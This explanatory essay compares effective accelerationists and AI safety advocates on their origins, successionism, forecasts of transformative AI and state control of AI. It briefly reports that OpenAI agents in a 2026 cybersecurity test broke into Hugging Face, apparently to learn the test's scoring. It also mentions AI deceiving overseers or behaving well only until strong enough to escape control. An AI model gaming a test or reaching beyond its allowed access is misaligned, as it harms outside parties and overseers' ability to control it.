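There is good evidence that accelerationism and AI safety have common origins. Verdon named his company Extropic, echoing the extropians. The extropians also had a "proactionary principle", under which anyone deciding whether to create a technology should count the harm of doing without it. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down is a form of murder is a more strident version of the same idea. Yudkowsky's institute began with a mission to accelerate towards AI. Effective altruism fits this shared history less well, because it started around 2009 as a movement against global poverty and took up AI later.

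Ancestry also proves less than Gebru and Torres need. Yudkowsky and Verdon drew on the same tradition, yet Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on the technology that Verdon wants to speed up. The tradition's eugenic ancestry is weak evidence too. The ugly statements Gebru and Torres quote from prominent figures are evidence about those figures, but we can learn very little about a programmer who joined LessWrong in 2015 from Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society in 1959.

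Some membership also overlaps, but most of the overlap is between AI safety advocates and AI companies. Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million and invested early in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud. This history is awkward for safety advocates who now fear what these companies may build, but it doesn't make Verdon or Andreessen members of any safety group.

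Some of the links are weak. Globaia records a $5.16 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as money for Musk's xAI because the centre's director advises the company. Jaiswal lists Andreessen and Moskovitz together among people who hold these ideologies "and/or" their techno-utopian vision, a description that could include almost anyone with high hopes for technology.

Several people in both camps have acknowledged common aims. When somebody asked on Twitter whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the term for that was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days while Altman was out, called himself a doomer who is "basically e/acc" about everything except the attempt to build human-level AI. Verdon said that his movement and effective altruism "align on quite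 a few things", but added that they were optimising for different things.

The difference Verdon mentions is bigger than Truthdig suggests. Torres quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, as saying that future civilisation should be big because one twice as large would be twice as good. But MacAskill says this only of a civilisation whose people are well enough off, and energy use doesn't measure how well off people are.

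In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would startle most people: human minds are nothing special, the future will get very strange very quickly, and intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise be struck by how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as choosing leaders by vote. Outsiders need to know these shared assumptions to follow the argument. But Brennan thinks Torres is wrong to treat anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

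The thesis therefore describes the founders and leading theorists more accurately than it describes everyone who now works on AI safety. Even among the founders, "family dispute" understates the disagreement. Torres jokes that the two sides would be lovers if they could get over their disagreement about the risk, but two sides that want the same future will not join forces while they disagree about whether pursuing it is dangerous.

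### Two further accusations

In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology writer Molly White argues that rich people can use either effective altruism or e/acc to justify nearly anything. She says both also assume that AGI is close, which draws attention away from badly paid data workers, biased algorithms and artists who have lost their rights. She suggests that no billionaire has adopted either philosophy and then concluded that his own fortune was indefensible.

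It is fair to ask what anyone has given up. Andreessen is a good example for White, who says he has bought three mansions in Malibu. Moskovitz is a harder case, since his foundation uses his wealth to fund housing campaigns and AI safety research. White grants that some effective altruists give away a large part of their income and live modestly.

Torres has since made a harsher accusation. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, published on 23 September, calls the ultimate aims of AI safety "broadly pro-extinctionist", at least as the field's founders conceived it. The argument has four steps:

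1. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for anything that would prevent a vast posthuman future. Never building the necessary technology would count.
2. Alignment means making sure that superintelligence doesn't cause an existential catastrophe.
3. An aligned superintelligence is therefore one that brings the posthuman future about.
4. In that future, posthumans have taken humanity's place.

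The first problem is in the third step. If a superintelligence cured malaria, did nothing else, and left people free to decide what to become, it would cause no catastrophe and create no posthumans. Most people who work on alignment would be delighted with it. The fourth step relies on a broad definition of extinction, which covers both a species being killed and its members choosing to become something else. People who dislike both outcomes may still consider only the first to be murder.

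### What e/acc took from Nick Land

The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc and was once largely a left-wing term. In e-flux (2025), the critic who coined it describes a movement that embraced technology to reach a future after capitalism, and finds few remaining adherents. The British philosopher Nick Land instead welcomed capitalism as a runaway process that builds machine intelligence, and wrote of a "disintegration of the human species" once AI is good enough.

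People disagree about how much e/acc owes to Land. Torres, who calls Land a far-right racist, sees only "some connection" and treats the movement as Verdon's invention. According to The New Atlantis, when Jezos announced e/acc in 2022, the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become just a buzzword. Andreessen's debt to Land is the easiest to document, because he credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" and lists him among the manifesto's patron saints. White points out that Land has advocated eugenics and something he calls "hyper-racism".

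Andreessen adopted Land's idea of the machine but not the ending Land gave it for humans. In Andreessen's manifesto, growth makes people better off. Verdon is closer to Land on the fate of humans. He and a colleague wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and that they want to minimise existential risk "to life itself, as a whole". They also wrote that they want more human flourishing and a growing population. They don't seem to have decided what to do if people get in the way of the expansion.

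### A civilisation with nobody human in it

Suppose that in the year 3000, ten trillion digital minds live around a hundred stars. They make friends, write music, argue about history and hardly ever suffer, but there are no humans. Has the future gone well?

Most people would first want to know what happened to the humans. They may have moved their minds into computers over several generations because they preferred it, with the last biological person dying of old age in 2300 among her digital grandchildren. Or an AI may have killed everyone in 2031, and its copies have lived happily since.

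Leading longtermists would probably accept the peaceful story. The philosopher Toby Ord, another founder of effective altruism, has written that keeping humanity forever as it is might "squander our legacy". Bostrom thinks that permanently ruling out such a transformation could itself be an existential catastrophe. Verdon presumably would not object either, given what he says about biology.

The massacre is more divisive, and Bostrom's own work supports opposite judgments of it. "Astronomical Waste" implies that ten trillion happy minds could more than make up for eight billion deaths, if digital minds count as our heirs. His 2026 calculation considers only people now alive, so it gives those minds no value and treats 2031 as a total loss.

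Both stories assume that the digital minds are conscious. The camps agree on this condition more than one would expect. Bostrom describes our replacement by machines without consciousness as an existential catastrophe. Musk wants to "maintain the light of consciousness", and Verdon and his colleague call its loss "the absolute worst outcome". The condition is hard to reconcile with Verdon's thermodynamics, and nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious. An AI trained on human writing could describe its joys and sorrows fluently whether or not it felt any.

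Torres infers from Bostrom's remark that longtermists would find it fine for conscious machines to replace us. The remark alone doesn't support that, because someone can fear one kind of replacement without accepting another. But some people, who call themselves AI successionists, do hold this view. They think a sufficiently impressive AI would be humanity's rightful heir.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity, which the market researcher Dan Faggella held in New York in September 2025. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether something else might carry it further. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Successionists object to extinction warnings and also to alignment, because they argue that it would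 be wrong to tie AIs to human values if AIs could become our moral superiors.

Others want the successors to resemble us, even if only faintly. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter over drinks that he could accept a future in which no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. By that standard, it would also live on in any books that outlasted us.

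Consent gets much less attention. A biologist at the same gathering looked forward to merging humans with AI and expected only a select group to make it through, which would leave everyone else with little say. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, calls superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution". Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that he has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying in 2023 that "we should not resist succession" even though AI could displace us from existence.

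Accelerationists also have reasons to object to a future without humans. Andreessen argues for speed because AI would save lives, and it can't do that if humanity dies out. The tech right wants America to beat China, but Americans would gain nothing from winning if they didn't survive. In 2015, Page accused Musk of speciesism, and Musk went on to found one company to compete with Google's AI company and another to connect human brains to computers.

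AI safety advocates have also attacked successionism. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity because they see it as the natural next step in evolution. He listed this motive alongside the desire for money and the fear that somebody else will get there first. Headlines such as Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* suggest that such people hide their views, but Page's and Sutton's are publicly known.

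On biological humans, then, Verdon is nearer to Ord than to Andreessen, whose argument gives him every reason to side with Krueger.

### Hendrycks's charge against the utilitarians

This disagreement became public among safety advocates on 9 September 2026, when Dan Hendrycks warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk.

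Utilitarians judge an outcome by the total well-being in it, and many count a digital mind's happiness the same as a person's. By Bostrom's 2003 estimates, the stars could support about 10¹⁵ times as many simulated people as biological ones, so biological humans would add very little to the total. That gives a utilitarian little reason to want them dead, because leaving them one star out of ten trillion would barely reduce the total. The danger is that a utilitarian would also give little weight to the risk of killing them by accident.

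Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of killing everybody, and in half of those cases the AI goes on to found a happy civilisation. Someone who cares about human survival would put the chance of disaster at 20%, while a strict utilitarian would put it at about 10%, because the happy civilisation makes up for the people who died. The utilitarian will therefore accept a riskier launch or a shorter delay, and can still sincerely say that extinction is a worry.

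Effective altruists discussed the charge on their forum in a thread called *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. The person who started it disagreed with Hendrycks's conclusion but praised him for stereotyping the movement fairly for once. Another participant answered that effective altruists are concerned about human extinction "almost obsessively". The participant added that a utilitarian can have good reasons to keep humans in control, because AIs might be incapable of well-being or might be miserable.

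The same participant complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, and argued that slave owners would also have disliked impartial ethics, since it would have required them to free their slaves. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an unwelcome conclusion refutes a principle. But it doesn't address the practical worry that a few employees could act on the principle at the expense of people who never agreed to it.

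Another commenter argued that successionists need alignment as much as anybody, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal without regard for human happiness or its own. If that is right, the half in the example above falls to nearly zero, and the utilitarian is back at 20% with everyone else. Someone who replied was less sure, because an AI told to maximise its own well-being might do so very effectively and wipe out humanity along the way. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, another post by an effective altruist, Barnett rejects the premise of a sudden takeover. He expects AIs with goals unlike ours to integrate into society instead of overthrowing it.

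Hendrycks proposes an alternative to utilitarianism called eigenism. Roughly, it gives others more weight the more closely they are connected to you, and he hopes that a long shared history would give AIs a selfish reason to care about people. Commenters worried that eigenism would also excuse favouring one's own sex, race or nation. One read a table in his paper as giving the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Hendrycks denies that eigenism supports racism.

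It is hard to say how many people fit Hendrycks's description. Vox's report shows that some AI company staff will spend a day discussing humanity's replacement, and that at least one of them is cheerful about it. But going to the symposium didn't necessarily mean agreeing with the idea. Brad Carson, a former congressman, went to say that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

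Some objections to successionism don't depend on what digital minds are worth. One commenter on the LessWrong post *The Memetics of AI Successionism* tried to summarize them as slogans, including "Let future people choose AI, not us". This is the safety camp's argument for keeping options open, and even a successionist who is willing to wait could accept it.

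## What each side means by transformative AI

Page, Krueger and the utilitarians Hendrycks criticises disagree about whether AI should replace humanity, but they all assume that it could. Many accelerationists don't assume this, and when they say AI will transform the world, they may mean something closer to the spread of electricity.

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. That says how big the change will be but not what the machines will do, and people use the phrase for three different claims:

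- (a) AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. It will spread through nearly every industry over some decades, and people will go on running things.
- (b) AI will do most intellectual work, including the research that produces better AI.
- (c) AI will become an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals on its own, and humans may be unable to control it.

Claim (a) would look wrong if, twenty years from now, AI had changed software and customer service but not most other industries. Almost everyone in this debate accepts it as a minimum. Someone who "stops at (a)" also treats it as the maximum, and would be wrong if AI had a much larger effect than electricity did.

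The best evidence against (b) would come from the AI companies, which are trying hard to automate their own research. If AI had beaten human experts on every exam for ten years and those companies still needed people to choose the experiments and judge the results, (b) would be hard to defend.

Claim (c) is harder to test. Evidence against it would be a long record of very capable systems not deceiving people or escaping when they had the chance and no reason to think anyone was watching. Even then, as Häggström's scenario suggests, a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop behaving well. Because (c) says only that this "may" happen, people who put the chance of losing control at 1% and people who put it at 99% can both accept it.

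Someone can accept (b) without accepting (c), because millions of artificial scientists might all stop work when told to. (c) doesn't require (b) either, since a system could escape control while it was still mediocre at science. People who accept (b) disagree about (c) partly because they disagree about takeoff speed, which is how fast AI would improve once it was doing the research.

### Where accelerationists stand

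David Sacks is the clearest example of an accelerationist who stops at (a). In August 2025, while advising the White House, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reproduces his reasons. He said five American companies were competing at the frontier, and open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. He expected many specialised products instead of "a single superintelligence capturing all the value". People still had to prompt the models and check their work, and the models were "at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", meaning they could not set their own goals.

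Most of this is evidence about markets. Sacks also noted, according to Fortune (2025), that the top models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and overtaking one another with each release. Close competition makes dominance by one company less likely, but five companies could each build a system that nobody can control. Only his remark about objective functions counts against (c), and he acknowledged that the situation could change.

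Marc Andreessen is harder to place. In May 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had reached AGI about three months earlier (TechRadar, *We crossed that about 3 months ago*, 2026), and he described the latest models as "as smart as a person". This sounds like (b), reached sooner than most safety advocates expected. But ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* notes that this was his personal assessment and that he gave no scientific definition of AGI.

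Andreessen expects much milder consequences. In January 2026 he compared AI to the philosopher's stone, then said that AI and robots were arriving just in time to make up for slow population growth. He expected the remaining human workers to be "at a premium, not at a discount". His firm's summary of the Rogan interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), describes AI as "cognitive augmentation" more than replacement. In an April interview he discussed breakthroughs in agents and in AI that improves itself. But according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he thought that utopians and doomers both expected change too soon, because changing eight billion people is messy.

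Andreessen therefore describes AI in the terms of (b) but draws the conclusions of (a). The two can be consistent, since hospitals could take years to adopt a machine as clever as a doctor. But if AI could do nearly all intellectual work more cheaply than people, a shortage of people wouldn't obviously make accountants more valuable. His forecast for workers makes more sense if "as smart as a person" means something less than "able to do a person's job".

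Verdon goes further. He seems to accept at least (b), because the indifference to biology he professed in 2022 would be pointless unless machines could one day do the thinking. He also comes close to (c), because in his doctrine civilisation is a process that no authority is clever enough to steer. Yudkowsky thinks this is a reason to stop developing AI, but Verdon concludes that nobody should interfere.

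### Where safety advocates stand

Amodei's 2024 phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" describes (b). By September 2026 he was also warning about (c). *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports his view that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Amodei's company, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

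Yudkowsky considers (c) close to certain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses "p(doom)" for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, lists his estimate as almost 100% and AI researcher Yann LeCun's as 0%. Amodei agrees with Yudkowsky that humans could lose control of such systems, but he runs a company that builds them because he thinks careful developers can keep control.

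Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts all three claims and gives dates for them. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. In November 2025, his median estimate for the arrival of an AI that could do virtually everything humans can was 2030.

Andreessen says AGI had already arrived by early 2026, which is years earlier than the safety advocate's date, but the two dates refer to different events. In June 2026, CSIS, a Washington think tank, introduced a talk with Andreessen by calling it a "settled question" whether AI will transform our world. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky would also say that it will, so it is worth asking what each side means by "transform."

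### The people who call AI normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, and will take a similarly long time to spread because companies have to learn how to use it and it has to become reliable enough to trust with important work. They have since renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, and it has published a discussion of why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find.

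Much of what Andreessen says about the pace of change agrees with that newsletter. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), the June talk at CSIS, he said that AI's largest effects were still to come and that many of the biggest barriers were institutional, such as regulation and a lack of infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to determine the pace, partly because people will be cautious about safety. Despite their similar forecasts, they favor quite different policies. Andreessen wants to remove the barriers, while Narayanan and Kapoor want independent auditors to examine AI systems.

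Sacks's and Andreessen's forecasts are closer to those of these two sceptics than to Amodei's or Kokotajlo's. When they agree with safety advocates that AI will change everything, they share only a word, which is the lowest of the four grades of agreement. Verdon and Amodei agree on (b), which is a shared claim, and both could turn out to be wrong.

### What the forecasters could sign

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a two-day workshop at which Kapoor of *AI as Normal Technology*, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a list of common ground, which Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also of *AI 2027*, helped revise until everyone was satisfied. The magazine Asterisk published it on 12 November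 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The statement depends on its definition of "strong AGI" as AI systems that can learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans do just as well but faster and cheaper. The two sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if somebody built and deployed it within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the second point because they don't expect strong AGI to be built and deployed that soon.

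Their other forecasts were:

- AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by 2027 or 2028.
- It might still fail at ordinary errands. None of them would be very surprised if AI couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.
- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and most people would still have jobs in early 2029.
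- AI would be at least as important as the internet.

They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current systems away from autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They thought governments should protect whistleblowers, hire people who understand the technology, and require developers to be open about their safety measures. Independent auditors should test systems during and after training. They agreed that the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good, but that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

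Some of this was easy to sign, because two people can agree that AI might ace every benchmark by 2028 even if one thinks it very likely and the other barely possible. The benchmark results also turned out to be weak evidence of which side was right. One of the tests they named was ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in its standard setup and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed. Both sides had allowed for scores like these. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that a machine that passes a test for software engineers is therefore a software engineer.

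The six shared a forecast, already in doubt, that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in October 2026 that AI had already made a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize, citing results in mathematics that included a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids move. These results should worry anyone who was reassured by the 2029 date, but whether they refute the forecast depends on how much people helped and on whether mathematics counts as science.

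They still disagreed about when and how (b) would come true. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, each two to four years later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027*. They expect progress to speed up sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from the real world, which is slow. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, but that people would still control it and decide how to use it.

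The dispute about (c) was narrower. Both sides want ways to control AI systems that work even if alignment fails. Narayanan and Kapoor think such controls can manage the risk. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to them from the *AI 2027* side, expects the controls to fail against systems much smarter than we are. That was one of six points in the reply, which also disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly and that there are strict "speed limits" on progress.

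Under the four grades, the Asterisk statement contains shared claims and shared proposals. People who disagree about (b) can evidently agree on audits. But none of the six is an accelerationist, so the statement doesn't show that accelerationists would sign it.

### Tool or agent

Researchers who have never joined either camp also disagree over (c). For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who replied rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and reported how well they knew various technical terms.

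Field found that people who expected AIs to be tools "without their own goals or drives" were also more likely to think that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI and that people overstate the risks of catastrophe. He calls this combination of views "AI as controllable tool". The opposite view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. People with the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AI off, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it built.

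These are clusters of opinions, not two groups of people. Field drew a network linking answers whose correlation was at least 0.25. Such links can appear even when most respondents are somewhere in the middle, as many seem to have been, since the average answer on whether AI will be a tool without goals was 3.06.

The best-known result is that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% also agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two answers don't necessarily conflict, but the overlap shows that agreeing with the first statement commits a person to little.

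Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. One of these is "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself and gain resources. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field then gave each respondent one of four texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None clearly changed anyone's mind, though a single short passage is a weak test.

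The sample was small and possibly skewed towards people who already cared about the subject. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study. Every average he gives for them is a multiple of one seventh, so he probably surveyed only seven of them. He also didn't ask anyone whether they were an accelerationist. At most, the survey suggests that people who want AI quickly tend to think that people can control it.

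### Pins on a board

A cruder measure comes from the Curve, a conference for AI safety advocates, accelerationists and policymakers. In 2025 and 2026, attendees stuck pins on a "technological Richter scale" to show how important they expected AI to be. Electricity and the internet are in the high 8s, fire and agriculture are 9s, and a 10 is comparable to the rise of the human species. Someone who stops at (a) should therefore choose an 8.

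Most attendees chose 10 in 2025. The only pin in the high 8s was an example placed by the person who set up the board. In 2026, Mowshowitz saw at least five pins in the high 8s and many more 9s. The average had fallen by 0.23 points, counting everything above 10 as 10, although AI had become much more capable in the meantime. Many attendees also picked a "normal technology" scenario as the future they expected.

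This is puzzling because another board showed that most attendees in 2026 expected AI to train a better successor on its own within two years, and many expected it within six months. That is a strong form of (b) and hard to reconcile with a future like the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Mowshowitz, who thinks only a 10 is defensible, concludes that many attendees are in denial.

A change in who attended could explain the drop just as well. People choose whether to attend the Curve, and since 2024 it has moved from debates between worried people and e/accs towards meetings between people from San Francisco and Washington. The boards don't show who placed which pin, so nobody can tell whether anyone changed their mind or whether the accelerationists placed the lower pins. An early count for 2026 also included spare pins by mistake, and correcting it made the drop smaller.

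### Whether 2026 changed anyone's mind

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. If so, they were still pursuing a target that people had set for them, which is consistent with Sacks's claim that models don't choose their own objectives. Safety advocates still see a control problem when an agent attacks an outside company to do better on a test, even if it didn't invent the goal.

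Before the attack, Andreessen said that AI had reached AGI and could improve itself. His language moved towards (b) in the first half of the year because models had improved, but his forecasts for jobs and the pace of change stayed near (a).

The clearest shift came from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. In September he wrote that alignment matters because people need agents "they can trust to reliably do what they ask", which sounds like what Jezos told Grimes. In November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that humanity might lose control of AI that improves itself, which is both (b) and (c). Common Dreams treats the post as a response to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, so a gain in capability may have influenced Wang more than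 any attack. Wang also wants the industry to change course, so he is a poor example of a converted accelerationist.

Sacks's language changed too, though it is less clear that his beliefs did. When Amodei and Altman said in September that development should slow, he told them to go ahead. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he argued that after the Hugging Face attack it was "simply good business" to trade some power for reliability. That treats a loss of control as a product defect, which fits (a). But he also told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. A year after expecting a market of specialised products, he was discussing superintelligence as something two companies could choose to build.

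He may have accepted Amodei's premise only for the sake of argument. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him as saying of the warnings on 14 September, "I think this is becoming a panic." In the same interview, which Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* also covers, he told AI companies, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." Yudkowsky has said much the same for years, but he thinks nobody can control it.

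## Distrust of censorship and of state control over AI

When David Sacks told AI companies in September 2026 not to build what they couldn't control, he left the decision to them. Accelerationists generally prefer it that way, because they expect a government that can stop an AI model to use that power for other things as well. Many AI safety advocates share the fear. But when people on either side complain about censorship or government control, they may mean any of four powers:

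- dictating what models may say, for example by making a chatbot repeat the official account of a war;
- licensing who may train them, so that nobody can build a powerful model without permission;
- monitoring computing to enforce a pause, by keeping track of the specialised chips that training requires;
- commandeering a company's models, by making the company supply them for uses it has refused.

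A person can consistently accept some of these and reject others. For example, someone can want inspectors in every large data centre and still think the government should have no say in whether a chatbot mocks the president.

### What models may say

Marc Andreessen attacked the power to dictate AI output in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He had sat on Facebook's board through years of disputes about moderating social media. He accepts that any platform will keep out some material, such as child pornography and incitement to violence, but argues that once a mechanism for removing it exists, officials and activists always demand the removal of other content they dislike. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", which would give whoever decides what it can output more influence than any social media censor.

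Vice President J. D. Vance made a similar argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity instead of AI safety, criticised European rules against misinformation, and promised that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". He also brought up an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black. Google had caused this with clumsy instructions about diversity, without any government order. The episode still hurt the safety camp. Vitalik Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that it had stretched the meaning of "safety" and probably turned a lot of people against the idea of AI safety.

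In July 2025, five months after Vance's speech, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality", and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. Sacks supported it. The government, like any customer, can choose what to buy, and the order left companies free to sell other models to everyone else. But training a separate model for the government is expensive, so the preferences of one very large customer may end up in the version everyone uses. By Andreessen's reasoning, a mechanism like this will also tend to grow.

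People who worry about extinction complained that companies had begun using "AI safety" to cover content moderation, such as keeping chatbots from insulting users, as well as preventing AI from killing everyone. Some safety advocates were exasperated enough to start jokingly calling their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism" to distinguish it. Andreessen mentioned the name in his 2023 essay and granted that it was at least clear. Four months later, he nevertheless grouped existential risk with "trust and safety", the industry's term for content moderation, in his manifesto.

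The two camps were once allies on this subject. In Wiblin and Buterin's *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration* (2024), Buterin recalls the summer of 2020, when Scott Alexander, who writes a popular rationalist blog, feared that The New York Times would publish his real name. Buterin says that future effective altruists and e/accs were then "totally on the same team" against what they saw as cancel culture. Max Read, in *What Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon tells us*, also lists a distaste for "wokeness" among the convictions that held rationalists and the tech right together. Both accounts concern attitudes toward newspapers and activists, so they are weaker evidence of how either group would respond to state censorship.

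The safety side's record on censorship has at least one large exception. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that publishing research into more powerful AI techniques should be illegal. They consider such a paper closer to a bomb design than to an opinion, and American law has treated nuclear weapon designs as secret since 1946. Their proposal would still ban the publication of scientific papers, and accelerationists can fairly call that censorship.

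The British and American governments have separated the risk of catastrophe from the problem of offensive AI output. Three days after Vance spoke in Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would work on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse images, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept the centre testing whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

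Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names but kept testing for the risks that most worried safety advocates. Neither accelerationists nor safety advocates had to give up much. Timnit Gebru's camp, which had wanted public bodies to examine biased hiring software, lost out.

### Permission to train

The camps disagree most clearly about licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Andreessen's essay, published three weeks later, compared companies that make such requests to the bootleggers of Prohibition, who profited from a ban that Baptists supported for moral reasons. Vance raised the same suspicion in Paris, advising governments to ask whom a safety rule benefits when a large company requests it.

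Many safety advocates would accept that risk for a chance to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it. Others have backed milder measures. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he supported SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, because it would have made companies disclose what they were doing and meet basic safety requirements. He recalls opponents replying that any government intervention would go so badly that having none was better.

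Governments can also use licensing to control what models say. A regulator who has to approve each model could delay one that criticises the government and claim the paperwork was the reason. A law could make this harder by listing what officials may test for, such as help with making a virus, and requiring them to approve any model that passes. That protects a company only if it can go to court and get a ruling before its model is out of date.

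### Whether a pause needs a police state

The main accelerationist argument against a pause is about enforcement:

1. A pause has to apply everywhere, or whoever ignores it will get ahead.
2. Enforcing it everywhere requires surveillance.
3. A body powerful enough to run that surveillance will become a tyranny.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the 2019 paper that alarmed bayeslord, Bostrom asks what would happen if someone invented a city-destroying weapon that anybody could make at home. One response he considers is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the feeds for people assembling the weapon. Bostrom does not recommend building this, but he argues that a world with such a weapon might have no better option. Andreessen's essay warns of a similar scenario, "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers".

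Yudkowsky and Soares accept the first premise, so they want a worldwide ban. The argument is weaker against the short pauses that Bostrom prefers, which need only one leading company or an agreement between the United States and China. Longer pauses have to include more countries.

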